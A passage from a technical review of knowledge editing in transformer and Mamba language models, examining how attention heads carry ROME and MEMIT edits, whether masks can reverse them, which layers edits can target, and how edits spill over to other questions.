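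| | Weight | Content score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| New content, old weight | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Old content, new weight | 0.75 | −2 | −1.5 |
| After the edit | 0.75 | 3 | 2.25 |

The contribution rises by 3.25, of which 2.5 comes from the change in content, −0.5 from the change in weight and 1.25 from the two together. Extra attention alone would have made the head favour Seattle more strongly. It helps only if the edit changes the content enough to make its score positive. If the edit had added 1 instead of 5, the content would score −1, and raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 would move the contribution from −0.5 to −0.75, further towards Seattle.

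The example leaves out that extra attention to "Needle" reduces attention to other tokens. If the head was also attending to "city of" and promoting cities in general, it now does so less. This hardly affects the relative scores of Paris and Seattle, but a word that is not a city could now outscore both.

An attention head can pass on an edit even if its attention weights stay the same, and its output will then be very different from before the edit. A change in a head's output is therefore not enough to conclude that attention itself has changed.

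### A head that switches from "controller" to "Intel"

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, followed an edit through individual heads of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model. They first mapped the parts the model uses for each type of fact. To do this, they set the connections between components to zero one at a time, and discarded each connection whose removal hardly lowered the log-probability of the right answer. The remaining connections, less than a tenth of the original number, formed the knowledge circuit. Run on its own, the circuit ranked the right answer among its top ten words for 73% of the facts used to build it, compared with 98% for the whole model. On held-out facts, the circuit and the whole model scored about the same, at 47% and 44%, and random circuits of the same size scored zero.

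In the unedited circuit for "The official language of France is", head 7 in layer 14 attends to "France" from the final position, and its output already contains "French". Under the logit lens, "French" becomes the top word at that position after the feed-forward layer in layer 17.

Yao and colleagues then used ROME to make the model complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel", which it had previously given almost no probability. Before the edit, head 3 in layer 15 attended to "Controller" and promoted that word. After the edit, the same head promoted "Intel", which ranked first by layer 15. When the researchers edited layer 6, 12 or 18 instead, the new word's probability always peaked a few layers above the edit, as expected if attention heads must first retrieve the word. When they fine-tuned layer 0, the edited feed-forward layer itself gave "Intel" a score above 10,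 and the word ranked first immediately.

This is direct evidence about the second stage after an edit, though it comes mainly from one fact. A head that used to repeat part of the subject's name now outputs the edited attribute. The description doesn't distinguish between a change in where the head attends and a change in the content it reads there. ROME writes at "Hub", the last subject token, and "Controller" comes before it, so the vector at "Controller" can't contain anything written at "Hub". If the head attended mostly to "Controller" before the edit, it probably had to shift some attention to "Hub" afterwards. But it may equally have attended to both all along, in which case the new content at "Hub" would be enough to change its output.

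An edit can also make an attention head extract the new fact when the question asks for a different one. Yao and colleagues changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China, then asked for the currency or capital of his home country. A head that had extracted the correct answer before the edit now extracted "China", and the model answered "China". The Intel edit, whether made with ROME or fine-tuning, also made the model name Intel as the creator of Windows Server. Yao and colleagues concluded that edits may leave the stored fact unchanged and "merely add signals" to the circuit.

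### Which layers raise the new answer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how much each layer adds to the new and old answers at the final position, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. For a component with output $c$, added to a residual stream $h$, the contribution to word $y$ is

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

where $p$ is the word distribution under the logit lens. They computed this before and after editing and compared about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning, and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights.

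In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers produced most of the gain for the new answer. Feed-forward layers at the final position added very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. In the middle of the network, both attention and feed-forward layers lowered the old answer's log-probability.

The second finding needs careful interpretation because a token's log-probability depends on the scores of all tokens. If a head raises the score of "Paris" and leaves the score of "Seattle" unchanged, the probability of "Seattle" still falls. A component can therefore appear to suppress the old answer when it only promotes the new one.

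Cao and colleagues' measurements are observational, but an editing method they built on them gives some causal support. For 120 CounterFact edits, they left GPT-2 XL's weights unchanged and adjusted its activations during the run, using a map fitted to activations at the final position. Adjusting the attention outputs of layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with 18% for layers 0 to 25. The same adjustment to the feed-forward outputs of layers 15 to 40 worked in 3%. Attention outputs above the usual editing layers are therefore a good place to insert a new answer, which fits the view that a ROME edit's answer arrives there.

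### One mask for thousands of edits

If every edit reaches the output by a similar route, different edits may depend on the same few weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B by looking for a single set of weights in the edited matrix whose removal would undo edits to unrelated facts.

The set takes the form of a mask $K$, a table of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying the edited matrix $\hat W$ by it, entry by entry, gives $\hat W \odot K$, in which every weight marked 0 is gone. Holmov and colleagues trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits from ten relations. Each training example brought its own edited matrix, and only the mask could change. The training loss had three parts:

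- The old answer should beat the new one by a clear margin.
- The mask should remove at most about 10% of the weights.
- The model's predictions should stay close to those of the unedited model.

They then applied the mask to 1,700 new edits and counted an edit as reversed if the old answer was again more probable than the new one. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once, trained the mask only on the last edited layer, and tested it on another 1,000. The table also gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

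| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: unedited | Edited | Edited, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
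| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

Without the mask, the old answer won in only 0.2% of the ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. By Meng and colleagues' efficacy figure, the unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the true answer in only about 78% of CounterFact records, so if Holmov and colleagues' sample is typical, the 82% with the mask means that it reverses nearly every edit it could. With the mask, the model's top word also matched the unedited model's in 77% of cases. On ten relations that were not in its training data, the mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

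To explain the result, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens on 1,000 facts to split the answer's score into contributions from each layer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited feed-forward layer contributed 4.55 to the new answer after a ROME edit, 35 times the 0.13 it had contributed to the original answer in the unedited model. Attention contributions then rose sharply in the layers above. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase at the edited layer was modest, and attention contributions jumped much later, in layers 19 to 21. With the mask in place, these attention peaks shrank or disappeared in both models.

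In a final experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during ROME editing, and edits succeeded in 38% of cases instead of 98%. They concluded that ROME and MEMIT leave the original fact stored but suppress it through "overattention", in which later heads attend too strongly to an oversized signal written by the edited layer. Earlier research had treated overattention as a side effect, but they regard it as the mechanism that makes edits work.

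### Did attention weights change?

The main analysis measures what attention layers contribute to a word's score, not the attention weights. In the worked example, that contribution would have risen from −1 to 1.5 with the weight fixed at 0.5. A signal 35 times larger at the subject should produce a large jump in later attention outputs even if every head's attention weights stay the same.

The appendices repeat the score analysis for MEMIT, describe which weights the mask removes, and track the activations of the most heavily pruned dimensions through the layers, but they too report no attention weights before and after an edit. The mask's effect on the attention peaks can't replace that comparison, because a mask that weakens the new content at its source will shrink everything that later heads copy from it.

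Another reason for caution is that Cao and colleagues found much the same pattern, with middle and late attention promoting the new answer, when they put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights. Attention contributions may therefore rise whenever a new answer reaches the final position, whatever its source.

This evidence does not rule out changes in the attention weights. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) links excessive attention to the edited subject with damage to other facts, but that attention may not be what makes the edit succeed. One test would be to run the edited model with its attention weights frozen at their values from the unedited run. If the model still answered "Paris", the new content alone would be enough for the edit to succeed.

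Holmov and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers above the edit contributed about as much to the new answer as they had to the old one, which they interpret as a sign that these layers still process the original fact. We would also see similar curves if the layers now supported "Paris" the way they used to support "Seattle". The "Italy" feature in Gemma-2-2B points to this second reading.

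### How unusual is the signal?

Comparing 4.55 with 0.13 makes the edit look more abnormal than it is. In normal recall, many layers contribute to "Seattle", so each layer's contribution is small. ROME has to produce the whole change from one layer, so a large value is expected.

ROME's implementation flaw, the mismatched keys in the released code, could inflate the signal further, depending on where it is measured. The flaw leaves the output at the last subject token of the editing prompt as intended but enlarges the edit's effect on other keys, including those at other positions in the same prompt. Holmov and colleagues don't specify the token at which they measured the 4.55. If they measured it at the last subject token, the flaw adds little. A measurement at the final position, "of", would mean that the edited layer also responds strongly there, where a well-targeted edit should write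 almost nothing, and that the flaw probably contributed.

The GPT-2 XL results for ROME show signs of the flaw. Holmov and colleagues made their edits with a toolkit called EasyEdit and don't say whether its version of ROME uses the corrected formula. Average perplexity more than doubled, and one edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million, the kind of collapse that Yang and colleagues traced to mismatched keys. (The reported average of 44.5 must exclude that edit, which alone would raise the mean of several thousand edits into the thousands.) But the flaw can't explain the mask's effect, because a mask reversed most edits made with ROME in LLaMA-3.2 and with MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, where perplexity barely changed.

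The LLaMA-3.2 results have a different weakness. The model gave the correct answer an average probability of about 0.00002 before editing, and gave the new answer about 0.0002 after a ROME edit. The reversal test therefore compares two words that have, on average, almost no probability.

### What the mask removes

A mask that sets weights to zero deletes more than the edit. Write the edited matrix as $\hat W = W + \Delta$, where $W$ is the original and $\Delta$ the update. Then

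$$\hat W \odot K = \hat W - W \odot (1-K) - \Delta \odot (1-K)$$

If an edit changed a weight from 0.30 to 0.31, the mask removes the full 0.31, not just the added 0.01. The old answer may return because the mask removes the edit, or because it removes original weights that the edit depends on.

Holmov and colleagues' figures suggest that the masking undoes edits mainly by removing original weights rather than ROME's update. Only 18% of the removed weights had received large updates from ROME. In GPT-2 XL, the size of the update was 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the masked positions. If these are ordinary Euclidean norms, the masked tenth of the weights held only about 1% of the squared change. Removing such a small share could still matter if the changes all push the output in the same direction, but it would be surprising if that alone undid most edits.

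A comparison with simpler pruning rules supports this reading. Holmov and colleagues reversed far more edits by setting the largest weights of the edited matrix to zero than by returning them to their original values. Zeroing removes the original weights as well as the edit, so losing those weights contributed to the reversals. Another hint comes from MEMIT, which spreads an edit to GPT-2 XL over five layers. The mask touches only the last of them, yet 74% of edits fail.

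However, the mask brings the model's overall predictions closer to those of the unedited model and returns the activations of the most heavily pruned dimensions towards their pre-edit trajectory, so it does not work by general damage. In GPT-2 XL, it removes nearly 75% of the weights for one output dimension and under 10% for most others. But perplexity rises slightly where the edit had done little harm, as we would expect if some of the deleted weights were useful. Restoring the original values at exactly the masked positions and applying the mask to an unedited model would help to separate the explanations, but the paper reports neither control.

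The experiment with the mask active during editing has a similar ambiguity. ROME's formula calculates an update for the whole matrix without accounting for the tenth of the entries that will be set to zero. With the mask active, the layer probably no longer returns the intended value for the subject's key, so the edit misses its target. This is close to applying the mask after the edit, which we already know defeats most edits. To show that an edit needs these weights, one would have to search for the best update that avoids them. Even without such a search, 38% of edits succeeded, so the masked weights are not strictly necessary.

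Some independent evidence suggests that edits share a component unrelated to their content. Friedman and Song looked at the features that appeared in Gemma-2-2B after MEMIT edits. One feature, in layer 7 at the subject, appeared in 12 of 25 mostly unrelated edits and had no recognisable meaning. The researchers suspect that it comes from the editing process rather than from the particular fact. It could be a sign of the shared structure that the mask exploits, but nobody has tested this.

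### Is the old fact still there?

The mask experiments are good evidence that the old fact remains somewhere in the edited model. The mask contains no information about the 1,700 test subjects, almost none of which share a name with a training subject, so it can't supply their attributes. The old answers must come from the remaining weights. This isn't very surprising, because ROME changes only one matrix out of dozens, and several sets of layers can often compute the same attribute. If layers above and below layer 18 also contribute "Seattle", the edit leaves their weights unchanged.

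The edited layer, layer 18, does however return a different vector than before for the key that "Needle" produces. If the old vector pointed towards Seattle, the edit has overwritten that layer's contribution to the old fact for as long as the update is in place. ROME can overwrite one layer's contribution while those of other layers survive, so "suppressed, not overwritten" is too simple a description of what it does.

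"Suppressed" is also ambiguous. The old answer's score may fall, or it may stay the same while the new answer's score rises above it. Holmov and colleagues' analysis of MEMIT in GPT-2 XL offers slight evidence of the second. After the edit, the edited layers contributed more to both the old answer and the new one than before. A vector that encodes both "a city in Europe or America" and a preference for Paris would have this effect.

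After the Eiffel Tower edit in Gemma-2-2B, features in layers 15 to 25 that had promoted the old answer at the final position stopped activating, including one that responds to "Grand Palais at Paris" and one that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris". If the new answer had only overtaken the old one, these features should have stayed active. The later layers apparently no longer received the information that had activated these features, either because attention heads copied different content from the subject or because the new content crowded out the old.

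## Which layers and modules an edit can target

On the two-stage account, an edit has to introduce a new value for the Space Needle at "Needle", the first token at which the model has the whole name, and below the layers where attention heads at "of" read that token. A value introduced in the top layer could not reach "of", because no attention layer is left to carry it there.

### ROME at every layer and token

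Meng and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at each combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where the scores for paraphrases and for neighbouring subjects both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was best at layer 18, which they used in their main experiments. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, changed the model's answers about other subjects, or both.

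These failures are unsurprising given how ROME selects its key. At "Space", the model has no access to the next token, so the key is the same whether "Needle" or "Shuttle" follows, and an edit has to affect both. At "located", the key depends on the wording of the relation, so a paraphrase may not produce the same key.

Meng and colleagues took the match between this sweep and causal tracing as evidence that they had found where the facts are stored. But both results are averages over many facts, and the averages can peak in the same region even if tracing any single fact doesn't help predict where an edit to it will work.

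### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison separately for each of 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20 (counting from 1), outside the range of 4 to 9 that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. If an edit has to go where tracing locates the fact, editing layer 6 should fail for those facts.

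Hase and colleagues edited every fact with ROME in nine different layers, from the first to the last, one at a time. They measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible gain in probability that the edit achieved:

$$\frac{P'(\text{Paris}) - P(\text{Paris})}{1 - P(\text{Paris})}$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the edit and $P'$ is the probability after. To measure the tracing effect, they restored clean feed-forward outputs in five adjacent layers and calculated the share of the lost probability that returned, using the highest value across tokens.

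At layer 6, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions that predicted the rewrite score from the edited layer, the tracing effect, or both:

| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
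| Both | 94.8% |

Once we know which layer was edited, the tracing effect adds 0.1 percentage points. The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset of questions, with a wider tracing window, and when the researchers zeroed activations instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This check matters because if a fact were spread over the whole network, every edit would hit a layer that stored part of it.

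### How much was there to predict?

The 94.7% mostly reflects whether an edit was in layer 28, the last layer, so it is less informative about the other layers than it looks. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so scores varied little among the others. The published errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 over all edits, which is roughly what we would get if edits scored 0 in one layer out of eight or nine and 1 in the rest. Edits in layer 28 have to fail because a feed-forward output at "Needle" in the last layer cannot reach "of".

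Tracing effects added little to predictions of edit success even when scores were further from this ceiling. Success varied more when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer instead of using ROME. The edited layer then explained 75.6% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 75.8%. ROME's paraphrase scores left even more variance unexplained, with 27.9% explained by the layer and 30.3% by both together. Even this small gain doesn't justify choosing layers with strong tracing effects, because in most layers, facts with stronger effects had a somewhat lower average of rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

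To detect essence drift, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model generate short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much less probable those descriptions were under the edited model. Edits to later layers generally did less damage by this measure, although edits to earlier layers scored better on the others. The best layer to edit therefore depends partly on which kind of failure matters most.

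### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Causal tracing restores a true answer after noise has damaged the subject, whereas ROME inserts a false answer on a clean prompt. To see whether this mismatch hid a connection, Hase and colleagues tried four other editing tasks:

- Tracing reversal makes the model give the answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of the true answer, "Seattle".
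- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Seattle".
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject and changes the weights so that the model answers "Seattle" anyway.

The experiments tested ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one or five layers on each task. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained variance most in fact forcing with five fine-tuned layers, from 63.4% to 66.6%. In the tasks without noise, the gain was at most about 1.5 points. For fact erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to help most, it was at most 0.3 points.

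Fact amplification and fact forcing both promote the true answer, so the noise probably explains fact forcing's link to tracing. But there is no practical need to edit a model to recognise a scrambled name. Hase and colleagues concluded that causal tracing doesn't indicate which layer to edit.

### Why so many layers work

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing identifies which vectors carry the information while the model runs, not which weights are best to change, so they don't infer that the method is wrong. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens, but they note that confirming that tracing predicts the best token would require a fact-by-fact comparison.

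Part of the explanation is that whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum, where later heads can read it. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how well such additions keep their direction in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Oskin added a small vector at a tenth of the token positions and compared it with the resulting change at the top of the network. The cosine similarity was 0.11 for vectors added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81 for those added before layer 11, depending on the kind of vector. The early vector is still in the sum, but the later layers' responses to it make up most of the change.

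Additions in early layers also spread further to other positions. When Oskin added something at the bottom of the network, the change at untouched positions was 40% as large as the change at the positions with additions, compared with 4% near the top.

A ROME edit can succeed despite these responses because ROME takes them into account when it searches for the edit's value, and it searches separately for each layer it edits.

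Redundancy may be another reason. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. An edit in one layer could then override what five or ten other layers contribute. Their suggestion is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact, and it fits the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues later found in LLaMA and Qwen.

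Hase and colleagues point out that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, which is a difficulty for their own hypothesis. Meng and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion about rearrangement, apparently from the same 2021 study. The disagreement matters less for editing than for storage, because layers don't have to be interchangeable for ROME to work in many of them, as long as it can find a suitable value for each.

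### Fine-tuning the attention weights

Since attention heads deliver the city to "of", we might try to edit them instead. Meng and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL with AttnEdit, which fine-tunes the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33 and limits the change in each weight to at most 0.001. Layer 33 is the centre of the region where attention had strong tracing effects.

Meng and colleagues edited a model's attention weights to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome. The edited model completed the original prompt with Rome, but when asked "What is the Eiffel Tower?", it described a symbol of France and placed the tower "right across from the Eiffel Tower". After a ROME edit, which changes a feed-forward layer, the model called the tower the symbol of Rome and placed it across from St. Peter's Basilica. Meng and colleagues took this difference as support for their view that feed-forward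 layers recall the fact and late attention only uses it to predict particular words.

However, AttnEdit and ROME differ in editing method as well as in the module they edit. Constrained fine-tuning of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 XL also generalises much worse than ROME, so AttnEdit's failure could be due to fine-tuning rather than to editing attention. Testing this would require applying the same kind of update to both modules.

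Adjusting attention outputs during a run can make the model give a new answer, as Cao and colleagues showed. It is harder to find a permanent change to the attention weights that works for every wording of a prompt about the Space Needle without affecting other landmarks.

### One feed-forward unit or one attention channel

Oskin used nearly the same procedure to edit feed-forward layers and attention in the same 12-layer model. The edits installed rules of the form "after token A, say token B", with pairs of common tokens chosen at random. Each edit changed one component that the model hardly used. In a feed-forward layer, this was one entry of the hidden activation, with the weights that activate it and the vector it writes. In attention, it was one entry of a head's value vector, with its input and output weights.

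Oskin set the input weights to respond to A and the output weights to promote B, without training. The table shows each edit at the weakest strength that worked. Rank 1 is the model's top prediction, and a lower loss on held-out text is better.

| Edited component | Held-out loss | Rank of B after A | Rank of B elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.173 | – | – |
| Feed-forward unit, strength 1 | 3.181 | 578 → 1 | 778 → 782 |
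| Attention channel, strength 8 | 3.501 | 108 → 1 | 826 → 1,142 |

Both edits made B the top prediction, but the attention edit did far more damage to the model's other predictions. Oskin counted an edit as successful if it put B in the top ten after A, did not promote B elsewhere, and raised the loss by less than 10%. 32% of feed-forward edits and 10% of attention edits succeeded. The trials covered seven token pairs, twelve layers and seven strengths, including some that were too weak or too damaging, so these figures don't show how often an edit succeeds at a well-chosen setting.

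Oskin attributes the difference to averaging. A feed-forward unit responds to the vector at its own position, while an attention channel receives a weighted average over all the positions its head attends to. If the head gives A only a small share of its attention, the signal from A is weak, so the choice of head matters. In a separate sweep, edits both worked and stayed local in 1% of trials when Oskin used the quietest channel in the layer, and in 8% when Oskin chose the head that picked up A most sharply.

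This task also favours feed-forward layers. B has to follow A immediately, so the edit can read A and promote B at the same position, whereas placing the Space Needle in Paris requires moving information between tokens. This difference also explains why Oskin recommends editing in the last third of the network, while ROME works best in GPT-2 XL at layer 18 of 48. A late edit is fine if the answer comes out at the edited token, but an edit at "Needle" has to be early enough for attention in later layers to carry the result to "of".

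Attention edits worked better when Oskin also changed the QK path so that the head attended to a chosen earlier token. The head then wrote a marker, which triggered a new feed-forward unit two layers higher to promote a target word. For 54% of 24 token combinations, at least one setting brought the target into the top ten within the 10% limit on loss. Oskin concluded that feed-forward layers are a reasonable default for editing, but not the only option.

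The 10% figure therefore applies to changes in what a head copies, with its attention pattern left unchanged. It also comes from a small model and from links between single tokens. It is still unknown whether an attention edit could store a fact about a landmark with a two-word name and still work when the prompt is paraphrased.

### Editing at the end of the relation

ROME's key at "Needle" can't depend on the relation, so a location edit also changes the vector the model uses for every other question about the Space Needle. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid this by editing at the last token of the relation. In the paper's prompts, that token is also the last one in the prompt, like "of" in the running example, so the key there can encode both the landmark and the relation.

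Their method, RETS, edits a feed-forward layer well above ROME's usual target: layer 36 in GPT-2 XL, 18 in GPT-J and 23 in Llama 2 7B. It keeps the form of ROME's update but replaces the matrix $C$ with

$$C + K_r K_r^{\top}$$

The columns of $K_r$ are keys from the same token in prompts about other subjects. This extra term, the subject constraint, penalises changes to the layer's output for those subjects.

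Liu and colleagues added a test to CounterFact that uses prompts about a different relation of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, a prompt could be about who designed it, and the model would pass if it still gave the architect's name a higher probability than "Paris". The last column of the table gives the share of these prompts that pass.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Other subjects | Other relations |
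|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without the constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 100.0 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 99.9 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, RETS | 98.3 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.1 |

After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer outscored the correct one on most questions about the subject's other relations. RETS prevents much of this, but it does worse on paraphrases and on other subjects. Both problems arise because RETS uses the key at "of", while ROME uses the key at "Needle". Rewording the relation changes the key at "of" but not the one at "Needle". Prompts about different landmarks that all end in "is located in the city of" probably have similar keys at "of", so without the subject constraint,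 RETS changes the answer for most other subjects in GPT-2 XL.

The constraint seems to make the edited model's text more repetitive. Liu and colleagues measured fluency with a score that falls when text repeats itself. For GPT-2 XL, the score was 623 after ROME, 626 after RETS without the constraint, and 577 after RETS with it.

Liu and colleagues think these results support a different account of recall, in which the model uses the relation's last token to collect attributes that fit the relation, and then selects the answer from them. When they ran causal tracing with noise on the relation instead of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs had by far the largest effect at this token. But the model also computes its prediction at this token, so a large effect there is expected on almost any account.

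RETS shows that an edit can bypass most of the transfer of information from "Needle" to "of". It inserts the new value at "of", where the model predicts the answer, in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL, by which point attention has done much of that transfer. The edit still needs attention to identify the subject, because without information from "Needle", the key at "of" could not distinguish the Space Needle from any other landmark.

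### ROME in a model without attention heads

Mamba is a language model that replaces attention with a running state, which it updates as it reads each token. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers and no separate feed-forward layers. Each layer updates the residual stream by

$$x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i)$$

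The vector $s_i$ contains information from earlier tokens, and $g_i$ is a gate computed from the current position alone. The model multiplies the two entry by entry, which is written $\otimes$. Two other matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, supply the inputs to $s_i$ and $g_i$.

Sen Sharma and colleagues edited each of the three matrices in every layer, using 2,000 CounterFact records. Edits to all three gave high overall scores in a range of early to middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ gave the best results. Tracing had given mixed evidence about which matrix to edit. The output of $W_o$ had the strongest effects at the subject, but only the gate's effects were concentrated there, as those of feed-forward layers are in transformers. Edits to $W_g$ worked in many layers but failed abruptly in some middle layers.

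For both $W_o$ and $W_g$, paraphrase scores fell after about layer 43. To find out when information leaves the subject, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the subject's input to the running state with an average value, ten layers at a time. On 700 facts, this lowered the probability of the right answer most clearly in the earliest layers, where the model has to combine the tokens of the name, and in layers 43 to 48. So edits stop generalising at about the depth where the model passes the subject's information on, as the two-stage account predicts.

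This blocking is less precise than attention knockout because it stops information from reaching any later token, not just the final one. So it can't show that the subject's information travels directly to the final position. The work also covers only one Mamba model.

Still, the results suggest that an edit at the subject can reach the output without attention heads, as long as some mechanism later moves information from the subject to the final position. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern comes from reading text in order, since a model can't recognise the subject until the end of its name. Mamba may also be more like a transformer than its design implies. Sen Sharma and colleagues cite other work that found implicit matrices in its layers that resemble attention weights.

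## How attention spreads an edit too far or restores the old fact

After a ROME edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model can pass the standard tests but still make mistakes when the prompt contains more than a plain question about the tower's city. It may answer "Paris" to a question about something else, or return to "Seattle" when other text comes before the question. Attention heads above the edited layer are involved in both errors.

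### "Paris" in answer to other questions

In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues made 1,683 separate edits to GPT-J with ROME. They tested each edit with two kinds of prompt that, unlike the usual neighbourhood prompts, mention the edited subject. Other-relation prompts are about a different fact concerning that subject, such as "The Space Needle was designed by". Distraction prompts give the edited fact, then begin a sentence about a different subject, as in "The Space Needle is located in Paris. Pike Place Market is located in". The model passes if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited answer, which is "Paris" in these examples.

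The researchers used GPT-4 to filter out questions whose answers an edit might legitimately change. For instance, if an edit makes the chemist Carl Bosch a Canadian citizen, his birthplace could reasonably change too, but his gender should not.

The pass rate on other-relation prompts fell from 79.73% before editing to 11.94% after it, and on distraction prompts from 61.99% to 30.42%. On prompts about other subjects that didn't mention the edited one, it fell only from about 82% to 80%. The damage therefore appears mainly when the edited subject is in the context. On other-relation prompts, the probability of the new object averaged 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer.

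These figures depend heavily on the choice of questions. Liu and colleagues used their own prompts about other relations and found a pass rate of 48.5% for ROME in GPT-J. The distraction prompts are also hard for an unedited model, whose pass rate falls by about 20 points when the sentence about Paris comes first. Attention heads can copy "Paris" from that sentence, so only the further drop to 30.42% is due to the edit.

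Some failures on other relations would occur even if the edit didn't change attention weights. After the edit, the vector at "Needle" contains "Paris", and subject heads promote it for every question about the tower. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the heads also attend to that vector more than they did before the edit.

### The substitution test

They began with a kind of causal tracing in reverse. They ran the edited model on a distraction prompt and saved its activations. Then they ran the unedited model on the same prompt, but at one token they replaced the outputs of six consecutive feed-forward or attention layers with the saved ones. If this lowers the probability of the right answer, the saved outputs contain something that causes the error.

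The whole edit lowered that probability by 5.26 percentage points. Substituting only the feed-forward outputs near layer 5, the edited layer, lowered it by up to 4.59 points. Substituting only the attention outputs at the final position in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the total, probably because they count the same signal twice, once where the edit writes it and again where attention delivers it to the final position.

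Because this test treats an attention output as a whole, it can't distinguish heads that attend more to the edited subject from heads that attend as before but copy new content.

### Attention drift and the wrong answer

Wang and colleagues therefore measured attention drift, the change in attention weights after an edit. For each head, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the final position's attention before and after the edit. They then summed the results over heads and over the layers where attention outputs had mattered most. The correlation between this sum and the probability of the wrongly promoted object was 0.49 on distraction prompts and 0.62 on other-relation prompts, so drift accounts for about 24% and 38% of the variation, respectively.

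Much of the relevant drift was in attention to the last subject token. The largest change in any one head's attention to that token, summed over layers, had a correlation with the wrong answer of 0.55 on distraction prompts and 0.53 on other-relation prompts. For the remaining tokens, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.42. The distance the edit moved the hidden state had correlations of only 0.01 and 0.31.

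A more forceful edit could produce the same correlations by changing the attention weights and separately making the wrong answer more likely. To test whether the attention change causes the error, Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on a test prompt, saved its attention weights, and inserted them into ten consecutive layers of the edited model. The heads in those layers then copied the new content from "Needle", but gave it the same weight as before the edit.

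Restoring weights in the middle and upper layers helped on both kinds of prompt. On distraction prompts, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% and that of the right answer rose by 28.6%. On other-relation prompts, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 89.6% and that of the right answer rose by 739.2%. The last increase is so large because it is relative to a very low starting probability. Restoring only each head's score for the last token of the edited subject improved the results about as much as restoring all the weights. This is good evidence that excess attention to the edited subject causes much of the spillover.

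### Restraining drift during the edit

Since ROME finds its new value by gradient descent, Wang and colleagues could add a penalty on drift to the search. They call the method Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR). It adds this term, multiplied by a small weight, to ROME's usual loss:

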